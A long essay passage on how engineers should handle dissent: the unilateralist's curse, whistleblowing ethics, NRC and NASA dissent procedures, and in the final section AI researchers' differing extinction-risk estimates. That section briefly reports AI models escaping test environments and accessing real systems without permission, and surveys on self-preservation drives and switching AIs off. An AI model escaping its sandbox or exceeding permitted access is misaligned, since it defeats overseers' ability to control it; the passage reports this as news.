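The curse arises when any one person can act without the others' agreement. It does most harm when the act can't be undone, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a milder form remains when it can, since undoing mistakes wastes resources. If each of the ten engineers had a 5% chance of asking their manager a needless question, there would again be a 40% chance that at least one of them did, but the group would lose only an hour and would still make the decision itself. The question might also reveal something the others had missed. Colleagues misuse the unilateralist's curse when they cite it to discourage someone from raising a concern in a meeting.

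Speaking can also be irreversible, depending on who hears. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' hypothetical cases, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the work is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon spread. Telling an institution's biosafety officer would have been much less risky.

A report to a regulator falls in between. Any one engineer can make it, but the regulator investigates before doing anything drastic. If the regulator dismisses nine in ten mistaken reports, each engineer's chance of causing a needless shutdown drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of the ten causes one drops from 40% to about 5%. Going to the press doesn't ensure a similar check, although a careful editor can provide one.

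When any one person can block a decision, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, and the group stops too many good projects. If a ten-member committee must be unanimous and each member has an independent 5% chance of wrongly opposing a sound plan, the committee will reject about 40% of sound plans.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared organizations in which any one person can approve a project with organizations in which everyone must approve it. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the formulas for two people. If each independently approves a project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) when either can approve it and p² when both must. If each would approve 80% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, then 96% of good projects and 19% of bad ones go ahead when either can approve, compared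 with 64% and 1% when both must.

A veto makes more sense for a committee that approves reactors than for a company choosing investments, because the committee has far more to lose from a bad project than from a delayed good one. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour letting one person approve a project were the more plausible, but they were comparing expected profits, and a company that loses money on a bad project can try another. A dissenter with a veto should still allow for being the most pessimistic of ten people. Usually the best use of a veto is to hold up approval only until a test is done. Blocking the approval for three hours while somebody does Turner's calculation does little harm even if she is wrong.

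An organization's rules determine whether declining to sign amounts to a veto, so they are worth reading beforehand. Before STS-121, two senior NASA officials who objected to the launch signed the flight readiness certificate with their objections written on it, which left the administrator free to proceed.

### The case against conformity

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

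They offer three replies. People may remember the unilateral acts that succeeded and forget those that failed. Counting the public among the voters might have changed the answer in Ellsberg's case. And even if unilateral action has done more good than harm, that may be because other pressures held people back too much and the curse partly made up for it. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises a related worry. If people already conform more than their own reasoning would justify, they may be at about the right level now, and deliberately applying the principle as well would overcorrect.

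A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further and argues that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress, because loyalty, imitation and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The curse hardly applies to them, because neither was in an honest disagreement with people who shared their aims.

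Two of the post's other examples are closer to an engineer's position. Much of the medical profession disagreed with Ignaz Semmelweis when he made doctors wash their hands before examining women in childbirth, but his colleagues could count the deaths and could have stopped washing at any time. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and so held back a response that nobody could have undone. Both men were right, and neither did anything irreversible. But the list includes only famous successes, so it has the same bias as a list of famous warnings. It leaves out people like Thomas Austin, who did lasting harm by releasing rabbits in Australia.

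A comment below the post suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan. The commenter argues that a group learns most from people who have formed their opinions separately, and that pressure to agree destroys that independence. This is a good reason to protect dissent inside an organization, where it helps the group decide, but a poor reason to let each dissenter act alone.

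Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. In his example, a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even if more cautious researchers would not, because many later stages exist to find side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to do most damage when a rare disaster would be enormous, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is new, and he mentions future AI as an example of all three.

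By that reasoning, an engineer at a licensed nuclear plant should worry less about the unilateralist's curse when reporting to the regulator than someone working on an unregulated technology. The engineer also has less reason to act alone, because there is a regulator to report to. Someone in an unregulated field has a stronger reason to go outside their organization, but is also more likely to do damage by it. Often the best option is to publish a general warning without the dangerous details.

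### When an engineer may or must go public

Going public needs a justification even when nobody doubts the dissenter's motives. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* identifies two wrongs it can involve: breaking a promise to an employer, and betraying colleagues, some of whom may lose their jobs.

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Richard De George. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it. Engineers may go public about an unsafe product if

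1. the harm it will do is serious and considerable,
2. they have told their superiors, and
3. they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong, and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

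These conditions fit a manager who ignores a known defect better than they fit an expert disagreement. The first condition concerns harm that the product will do, but an engineer with a minority judgment often thinks the harm has a 3% or 20% chance. If the condition requires near certainty, almost no such engineer would be permitted to go public. If a sincere belief is enough, the conditions for permission do not test the evidence, so all ten engineers in the chemical plant example would be permitted to make the mistake. Exhausting the internal channels helps because other people then have to look at the case, but a determined person can go through all of them without listening to anyone.

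De George's fourth condition is the hardest for someone in the minority to meet. If nine qualified people have studied the evidence and disagree with a tenth, an impartial observer will probably side with the nine unless the tenth can point to a specific error. So under De George's test, someone in the minority will usually have no duty to go public, even if the danger is real.

A dissenter can often prove, though, that a required analysis is missing or an assumption is untested. Turner could not convince an impartial observer that one heat exchanger was inadequate, because nobody knew whether it was, but she could easily show that the committee had not done the calculation. Camarda could not show that the crew was in serious danger, but Olivas, who supported the flight, agreed with him that the Crack Indication Tool could not predict how cracks grow. A dissenter who takes a claim of this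 kind outside the organization comes much closer to meeting the condition and gives a regulator something definite to check.

The order of the conditions can also be too strict. TU Delft's engineering ethics course *When is whistle blowing morally required?* restates the test so that engineers need to use only as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety. This is an improvement, because appealing to a board that meets next month doesn't help if the launch is tomorrow.

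Michael Davis made a more basic objection in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), arguing that the standard theory does not fit what is known about real whistleblowers. They suffer greatly for speaking out, which is odd if the duty is simply to prevent harm when one easily can. Some reveal wrongs that threaten nobody's safety, and most fail to prevent the harm. Davis's main example is Boisjoly, who testified about Challenger after the astronauts had died, yet people still think of him as a whistleblower who did the right thing.

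Davis derives the obligation to speak out from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. Whistleblowers usually contribute to the wrong through their own work, and they stop taking part by speaking out. On this view, Boisjoly owed the commission the truth because the booster was partly his work, whether or not his testimony saved anybody.

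Critics have defended the older theory. The philosopher David Kline argues in *On complicity theory* that Davis cannot explain why the public supports whistleblowers even though their disclosures may harm companies. If whistleblowers acted mainly to avoid complicity, strangers would have little reason to be grateful. Kline also thinks Davis misread some of the famous cases, including Challenger.

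The complicity theory has a different weakness when the disagreement is honest. Colleagues who have studied a risk and sincerely think it small may be mistaken, but they aren't obviously doing wrong, and without wrongdoing there is nothing to be complicit in. So the theory rarely gives someone in the minority a duty to go public. It does explain why they may refuse to sign. An engineer who signs is claiming to believe the system is safe, and making that claim falsely is wrong whether or not the system fails. The theory also gives them a good reason to leave the work, which fits the willingness of NSPE's board to let engineers refuse to work on a machine they honestly thought was dangerous.

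Both theories leave open how much anyone can demand of a person who stands to lose a career. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, points out that whistleblowers often lose their jobs and sometimes go to prison, and asks whether speaking out is better understood as going beyond duty. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010), in *Risky Rescues and the Duty to Blow the Whistle*, think that a moral duty to blow the whistle may be defensible but that a legal one isn't feasible.

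*Ethics for Professional Engineers*, an EZ-PDH training course, describes NSPE Case 82-5, in which a defence company rejected an engineer's reports of waste and delay by subcontractors. NSPE's board found that the engineer had no duty to keep pressing the issue but had a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience". Nobody's safety was at stake, so the ruling does not carry over directly to safety disputes. Still, an engineer who remains convinced of a safety problem seems to have the same right, without a duty, after colleagues have properly answered the objection and the internal channels have run out.

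Oxford University Press mentions another justification, that whistleblowing is right whenever it increases people's autonomy. Taken literally, that would justify far too much, since almost any leaked document gives somebody information that helps them make a decision. But it suggests telling the people whose decisions depend on the information, such as a crew whose spacecraft has a disputed heat shield, which is a much smaller step than telling a newspaper.

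Releasing secret material is harder to justify than stating a concern. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls the unauthorized disclosure of state secrets a form of "political vigilantism", which may still be justified if it is suitably constrained and reveals something the public ought to know and discuss. Ellsberg has a strong claim under that test, but the ten engineers do not, because the public can discuss whether chemical plants are secure without instructions for attacking them.

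### Matching the action to the disagreement

The right action depends mainly on what the two sides disagree about. Each step in the table below assumes that the previous one has failed and that the estimate still exceeds the threshold for the next. The last column also assumes that the danger is too urgent for further argument.

The final row covers concealment, because a dissenter trying to settle an honest disagreement sometimes discovers it. No row lists releasing dangerous details or sabotaging the work as a recommended action.

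| What the disagreement is about | Where to start | If colleagues look again and do not move | What would justify going outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Send the evidence with a written estimate, and ask colleagues to estimate again | Lower the estimate, and put any remaining doubt in writing | The person who decides has not seen the evidence, and an appeal upward has failed |
| The model of the failure | Request a test, with predictions from both sides beforehand | Vote no or decline to sign, then appeal upward | The organization refuses a feasible test, and an outside specialist shares the concern |
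| Acceptable risk | Give the risk owner both sides' estimates | Accept the decision, or leave the work | The people who would bear the risk do not know about it |
| Who must prove what | Ask the risk owner to state the standard of proof | Vote no if the analysis falls short of it | The law sets the standard, and the organization is not meeting it |
| Whether someone is hiding evidence | Ask for the evidence in writing | Appeal to someone outside that chain of command | The evidence bears on safety and the organization still withholds it |

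## Using a formal dissent procedure

An engineer who votes no or raises an objection with someone senior still needs an answer. In a formal dissent, the engineer puts the disagreement on record, and the organization's written procedure requires someone to reply. The NRC and NASA both have such procedures, which differ mainly in how much power they give to specialists who object.

### Two ways to object at the NRC

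NRC employees can file a non-concurrence against a document the agency is still drafting, or a differing professional opinion against a position it has already taken. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin' at the NRC*, illustrates the difference with an inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed the draft, and any of them could have refused to concur. An inspector who had no part in the report could not have done so, but could have filed a differing professional opinion once the agency issued it.

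The agency's directives of 2020 and 2023 set out the steps, and a revision in March 2026 cut the time for them.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft | Nearly all employees, and contractors |
| Who reviews it | Managers and staff responsible for the document | A panel, normally of three people |
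| Who decides | A senior manager above the person signing the document | Usually the head of the office that issued the position |
| Where to go next | File a differing professional opinion | Appeal to the agency's top staff manager, or in some cases to the commissioners (employees only) |

Under the rules in NRC (2020), employees should normally try to settle a disagreement informally before refusing to concur with a document. If that fails, they give their reasons on a form, usually within five business days of announcing the objection. Their supervisor adds comments, and the senior manager considers the objection before the document goes out. The form, NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, lets filers record at the end that they accept some of the changes but still object.

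Employees can also ask to have their names taken off a document. This is easier, but it does not count as a non-concurrence, so the procedure doesn't apply and nobody has to answer the objection. The supervisor must tell the person signing about the disagreement, but the official copy will not show that the employee was asked to concur. Someone with a safety objection should therefore use the form.

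A differing professional opinion gets a more independent review. NRC (2023) requires the filer to identify the disputed position, explain the objection and its importance for safety, describe what could happen if the agency does not change the position, and propose alternatives. The filer can nominate panel members, and the panel should normally include one nominee. Its chair usually comes from another office and can't be the filer's supervisor. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position.

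The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer and then investigates. It must ignore the filer's qualifications and possible motives, which helps a non-specialist who has spotted a real flaw. Its report is advisory, and the office head makes the decision and explains it in writing. An employee has 15 business days to appeal. The appeal doesn't require a second panel, and its result is final. The filer must then carry out any work that follows from the decision, but can still take a safety concern to the agency's inspector general or to Congress.

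Filers can ask for publication when the case closes, and managers decide how much to release. Either way, the agency keeps the file for 30 years. Without publication, outsiders can't check whether the answer dealt with the objection. A recent NRC staff paper to the commissioners on changes to reactor oversight mentions a non-concurrence but puts both the objection and the reply in a non-public enclosure.

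### What NASA changed after Columbia

In 2003 the engineers on Columbia's debris team needed managers' approval to get photographs of the wing, and the managers who refused were also responsible for the shuttle's schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that an independent technical authority control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

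NASA now separates two kinds of authority. Project managers hold programmatic authority, which covers budget, schedule and results. Engineering, safety and medical officials hold technical authority, and their funding does not come from the project. A manager who wants to accept a significant safety risk needs their formal agreement. If the risk is to people, those people or someone speaking for them must also consent. In the NRC's 2018 review of its own procedures, Harrison concluded that the NRC did not need to copy this separation because its programme and regional offices already had technical authority.

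After the accident, NASA also wrote a formal dissent procedure into its project rules. Staff who disagree with a decision can object but support it anyway, or they can raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They present this to the next level of management in both the project's chain of command and the technical one. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal to the level above, and eventually to NASA's administrator.

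Writing up the dispute jointly is a good idea because each side has to state its case in terms the other will sign. Camarda and NASA's heat shield specialists produced no such document before the Artemis II meeting.

The objections O'Connor and Scolese raised before STS-121 got a full hearing, unlike Rocha's request for photographs of Columbia, but the administrator still decided to fly. So NASA's arrangement makes an objection much more likely to reach the person who accepts the risk, but that person can still reject it.

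The arrangement also depends on people coming forward. Harrison reports that NASA accepts anonymous dissents and has an ombudsman, but that the agency measured how well its procedure works only through questions in staff surveys, which provide little evidence.

### The NRC's faster timetable

On 6 March 2026 the NRC introduced much shorter time targets for both of its procedures. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days, and that the agency now aims to finish them in 11 to 15. The goal for differing professional opinions was 135 business days, which the agency did not always meet, and is now 11 to 21.

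The 135 days consisted of 10 for screening the filing, 10 for trying to settle it quickly, 10 for appointing a panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the office head's decision. The whole procedure should now take less time than the office head used to have for the decision alone.

The agency expects to save time in several ways. A new screening tool ranks objections by safety significance, and the agency puts more effort into those that rank higher. Staff check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. The people who handle an objection now work on nothing else until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. This last change could save a great deal of time without making the review less thorough.

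Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve these disputes and that many were not very significant for safety. The 2024 ADVANCE Act had also required the agency to keep a dissent's effect on schedules in proportion to the issue's safety significance, and the president had ordered greater efficiency. King said the reviews would be as thorough as before.

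Other people had recommended something similar. In 2018 Harrison interviewed NRC staff and managers, power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency. They largely agreed that the effort spent on an objection should match its importance, but that the agency should not make it harder to file one. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, report that former NRC officials at a workshop wanted faster answers and more ways to settle disputes early. Their organization promotes new nuclear energy, so it has an interest in faster decisions, but dissenters also benefit, because an answer that arrives six months after a decision has taken effect may be too late to prevent harm.

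However, the agency's 2023 directive warned against a "schedule-driven process" that ignored how serious and complex the issues were. The new targets make that kind of process more likely. The agency tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, but that is weak evidence of how it will work for a complicated differing professional opinion. The panel on the Palo Verde generator might have found less to support the filer if it had had only three weeks.

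Screening has a subtler weakness. Ranking an objection by safety significance requires an estimate of the risk, which may be what the dissenter disputes. Suppose a failure would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 if the screener uses the majority's estimate of 1%, but $200,000 on the dissenter's estimate of 20%. A screener who relies on the agency's existing analysis will tend to give a low rank to any objection that the analysis is wrong. Screeners would do better to rank objections by how serious the harm would be if the dissenter were right, and then ask whether the dissenter has evidence.

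The NRC handles about ten or fewer of these disputes a year, so the total saving will be small. But a single dispute could hold up a document for almost three months.

Staff objections matter more than usual now because the NRC is rewriting so many rules at once. In a letter to the agency's chairman dated 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 27 rulemakings under the presidential order, affecting 47 regulations, and questioned whether the agency had properly considered their combined effect on safety (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes, with the managers' responses, within 15 days.

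The letter does not mention the new timetable for dissents, but the requested documents would show how fully managers answered objections once they had only two or three weeks.

### What happened to people who filed

In 2013 the NRC's enforcement office surveyed employees who had filed non-concurrences. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards and 63% felt excluded from work activities. A quarter thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and a quarter reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views.

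Nine people who had filed differing professional opinions were much happier. NRC (2014) reported that all nine thought management had heard their views, eight said the agency had understood them and treated them fairly, and six had received an award.

Differing professional opinions may be safer to file than non-concurrences, because outsiders review them, whereas a non-concurrence goes to managers in the chain of command responsible for the document. But the samples are too small to show this. Even if one filer in four had a bad experience, nine randomly chosen filers would all be satisfied about one time in 13. These nine were also not a random sample, because the agency surveyed only filers who still worked there.

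The non-concurrence survey may not have been much larger. Government Executive does not give the number of replies, but 75%, 63%, 25% and 25% match six, five, two and two people out of eight. The most alarming figure, 75%, might therefore describe six people. The 32% can't come from eight people, so more people may have answered that question.

*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) applies the same sort of arithmetic to a page of results that the agency had blacked out before releasing it, using a clean copy that Lochbaum had obtained. In the 2013 survey, the percentages for people who had filed differing professional opinions were multiples of one ninth, which suggests nine replies, and some of those people reported harm. They were probably the same nine who had given the favourable answers. In the next survey, in 2016, every figure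 was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one reply. Utility Dive reported that all the responses that year described exclusion from work and missed advancement, which makes the problem sound much worse than it was if only one person replied.

These results come from a study included in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study warns that the answers record what filers believed, and that no reprisals had been established. In 2010 the agency's inspector general found several employees whose ratings fell in the period right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the cause. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such surveys, while people who fear for their careers may avoid them, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased.

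In the agency's much larger surveys of its whole staff, 77% of employees thought it was safe to speak up in 2015, compared with 45% in 1998. But 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. About 15% would not use the formal procedures, and most of them feared the consequences.

Most of these employees had never filed anything, so their answers show what people expect, not what happens to filers. Still, people who expect to suffer for filing are likely to keep quiet. The NRC has taken similar answers seriously at nuclear plants. Lochbaum points out that the agency kept the Davis-Besse reactor shut until spring 2004, partly because the owner had not done enough to restore a proper safety culture. Staff there had answered questions about raising concerns much as the NRC's own employees later did.

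The 2023 directive forbids reprisals and lets employees prepare a filing during working hours. An engineer should keep copies of past performance reviews, which make a sudden drop in ratings easier to prove.

### A model dissent

A good dissent is short enough for a busy manager to read and specific enough to answer. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a pump seal will fail at 20%, while nine colleagues say 1%. The engineer might write:

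> I object to the decision of 3 March to run the new cooling pump for a year before its first inspection. I think the shaft seal may crack in that time and spray scalding water into the pump room. The thermal analysis assumes a steady temperature, but the pump will heat and cool about 300 times, and each cycle hardens the rubber. My own estimate of the chance of failure is 20%. My nine colleagues, who all rely on that analysis, estimate 1%. Allowing for their view, I would put it at 10%. In the supplier's test, one of four seals cracked within 300 cycles, though my colleagues think that test was too harsh. I propose putting 20 seals through 300 cycles at normal operating temperatures, which would take two weeks and cost $10,000. I ask that the pump stay off until we have the result. If I am right, about four seals will crack. If none does, I will withdraw this objection.

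The engineer reports both the original 20% and the 10% that results from counting the nine colleagues as one opinion, because they share an analysis. The engineer also mentions the best objection to the evidence, which the colleagues would raise anyway.

The test needs enough seals to settle the argument. If the true crack rate is 20%, the chance that none of 20 seals cracks is only about 1%. If it is 1%, the chance is 82%. With only four seals, an engineer who was right about the 20% would still see no cracks 41% of the time, and would then have to keep a promise to withdraw a correct warning. One crack out of 20 would settle little, but two would be nearly nine times as likely at a 20% rate as at 1%. Both sides should agree on how to read these results before the test starts.

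The NRC's form for differing professional opinions covers much of this, including the disputed position, the consequences and an alternative. It doesn't cover the probability or what would end the objection, and filers should add both. Without a probability, managers can't tell whether the engineer expects a disaster or merely can't rule one out. If the filer doesn't say what would end the objection, managers may suspect that no test would be enough.

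The engineer also avoids accusing anyone. The NRC asks filers to leave out names and disparaging remarks, and sends allegations of misconduct to the inspector general. An engineer who suspects someone has hidden test results should report that separately, so the panel can concentrate on the seal.

### How procedures fail

Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two procedures from staff, managers and outsiders. The concerns included late communication, unclear issues, a lack of independence and the time the procedures took.

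A dissenter who files late loses most of the benefit. When someone objects to an NRC draft, the document's due date determines how quickly the objection is handled, although the person signing the document can allow more time. An objection filed just before the deadline will get a hurried answer or cause a resented delay. Once the agency has issued the document, the filer has to argue against a position that is already in use. Turner would have done better to ask for her calculation when the draft first went round than after six people had voted. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had hours to make their case, though Boisjoly had been asking for more work on the joint for months.

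An objection can also be too broad to answer. A panel can do little with "the agency's risk analysis is unreliable", but it can check whether an analysis left out heating cycles. In the heat shield dispute, Camarda's point about crack growth was easy to check, but the complaint that engineers ignored unwelcome evidence was much harder to settle. A vague filing at the NRC can be hard to correct later, because the agency will not normally consider the same person's issue again without significant new information. The filer also has to get the summary of the issues right, because the panel and any appeal are limited to what it covers.

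The hardest problem to avoid is having reviewers who helped make the original decision. Sometimes everyone who understands a subject has worked on it, and the NRC requires the panel to exclude such people only as far as possible. Even when the panel is independent, the office head who usually decides the case is responsible for the disputed position and helps choose the panel. The office head may be fair but has a reason to hope that the objection is wrong. Filers can improve their chances by nominating a panel member the office head will respect, since a known ally would be easier to discount. The panel can also bring in outside specialists, such as those from a national laboratory, though that will be harder to arrange within 21 days.

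## AI researchers whose risk estimates differ from their colleagues'

Turner and her committee could have settled much of their dispute with three hours of arithmetic. AI researchers disagree about whether the systems they are building might one day kill everyone, and they can't settle that by calculation. They can still write down estimates, sort out what they disagree about and ask for tests, as other engineers do. But they also have trouble working out who the majority are, which was easy at the nuclear plant.

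### How far apart the estimates are

The most widely quoted figures come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which 2,778 AI researchers answered. One question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

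The survey's median estimate was 5%, but high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%, so someone can correctly quote either figure as AI researchers' estimate of the risk. Half the respondents said 5% or less, which means the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

The wording of the question also matters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that in the 2022 version of the survey, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Some of these numbers are clearly rough guesses, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and can't be more likely than all of them together.

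In a newer poll, 89 audience members answered nearly the same question before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, presented the counterarguments. The median answer before the talk was already in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The poll reveals little about expert opinion, because people who attend such a talk are not typical and the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

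### Why the least familiar are the least concerned

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for six of the statements. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

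| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
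| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and people in the other saw it as an agent that might escape control. The groups disagreed much more about whether people could switch off an advanced AI than about whether it would try to preserve itself. Two colleagues trying to find where they disagree could well start with the first of these questions.

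Agreement was also wider than the two clusters suggest. About 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people overstate those risks. Some must have held both views, which are compatible.

The respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the argument that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

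One possible explanation is that many researchers put the risk near zero because they have never encountered the argument for a higher figure, and that some would change their minds if they did. The Harvard poll offers some support for this. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates after an hour of discussion and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

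The other explanation is that concerned people choose to study safety. Someone who already thinks AI might be dangerous reads about instrumental convergence, while someone who thinks the idea is silly has no reason to. The Harvard poll is weak evidence against this explanation. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject did not give higher estimates than people who knew less, but everyone there had chosen to attend. The rise in newcomers' estimates after the talk is weak evidence too, since they had just spent an hour listening to a persuasive speaker.

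Field's survey can't separate these explanations because it recorded what people knew and believed at about the same time. It also included very few safety researchers, apparently only seven, since their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also based. They may have learned the same arguments from the same people, so their answers may not be independent.

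Safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar than the other researchers with technical machine learning ideas, so each side can accuse the other of ignorance. A dissenter can ask a colleague with a low estimate whether they know the argument for a higher one, just as an engineer can ask whether colleagues have read the test report.

### Who is in the minority?

A researcher who puts the risk at 10% is above the median of the 2023 survey, but Field reports that roughly 40% of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. At the Harvard event, the same researcher's estimate would have been lower than most, since 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or higher. The estimate might seem alarmist in a university department and sceptical on a safety team, so a researcher could move from the minority to the majority by changing jobs, without anyone learning anything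 new about AI.

Counting only peers doesn't fully solve the problem. Christensen asks whom one would have bet on before the dispute, but that question has no good answer here because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Colleagues can also be peers on only part of the question. A safety researcher may know more about how an AI could deceive its makers, while an engineer who trains models may know more about what the next one will be able to do.

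Researchers can at least avoid choosing experts to fit a conclusion they have already reached. Someone does this if they cite the 2023 survey's median when arguing with worried colleagues but dismiss the same survey as uninformed when arguing with relaxed ones. It is better to write down beforehand whose opinion would count and why.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had escaped their test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

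On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August, 1,324 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signers wanted a way to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sensibly support this request.

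The signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI company DeepMind, according to a count reproduced by thezvi (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. These small shares don't make theirs a minority view, because many people never sign letters. In a copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous even though their own executives were on the list.

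On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and the worry is that a self-improving one could build its successors faster than people could check them. Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff, unlike OpenAI's, understood what was at stake but were locked in a race to build superintelligence first.

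Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

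Comparing Hubinger's figure directly with the surveys understates his estimate of the risk, because his figure covers only the death of everyone within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and included permanent loss of power. To be consistent, his answer to the survey question would have to be at least as high.

Marks's remark can be read in the same two ways as Field's result. Senior staff see unreleased models and internal test results, so they may be more worried because they know more. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as more safety-minded, so people who joined early may already have been more worried. Marks was giving an impression, and Anthropic has published no staff estimates that would test it. A private estimate from each employee, recorded with their seniority and joining date, would help show which reading is right.

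Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within about a day. Some commentators suspected that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their own value. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by talking up the company. He had also released no technical secrets, so others could answer him, and the unilateralist's curse hardly applied.

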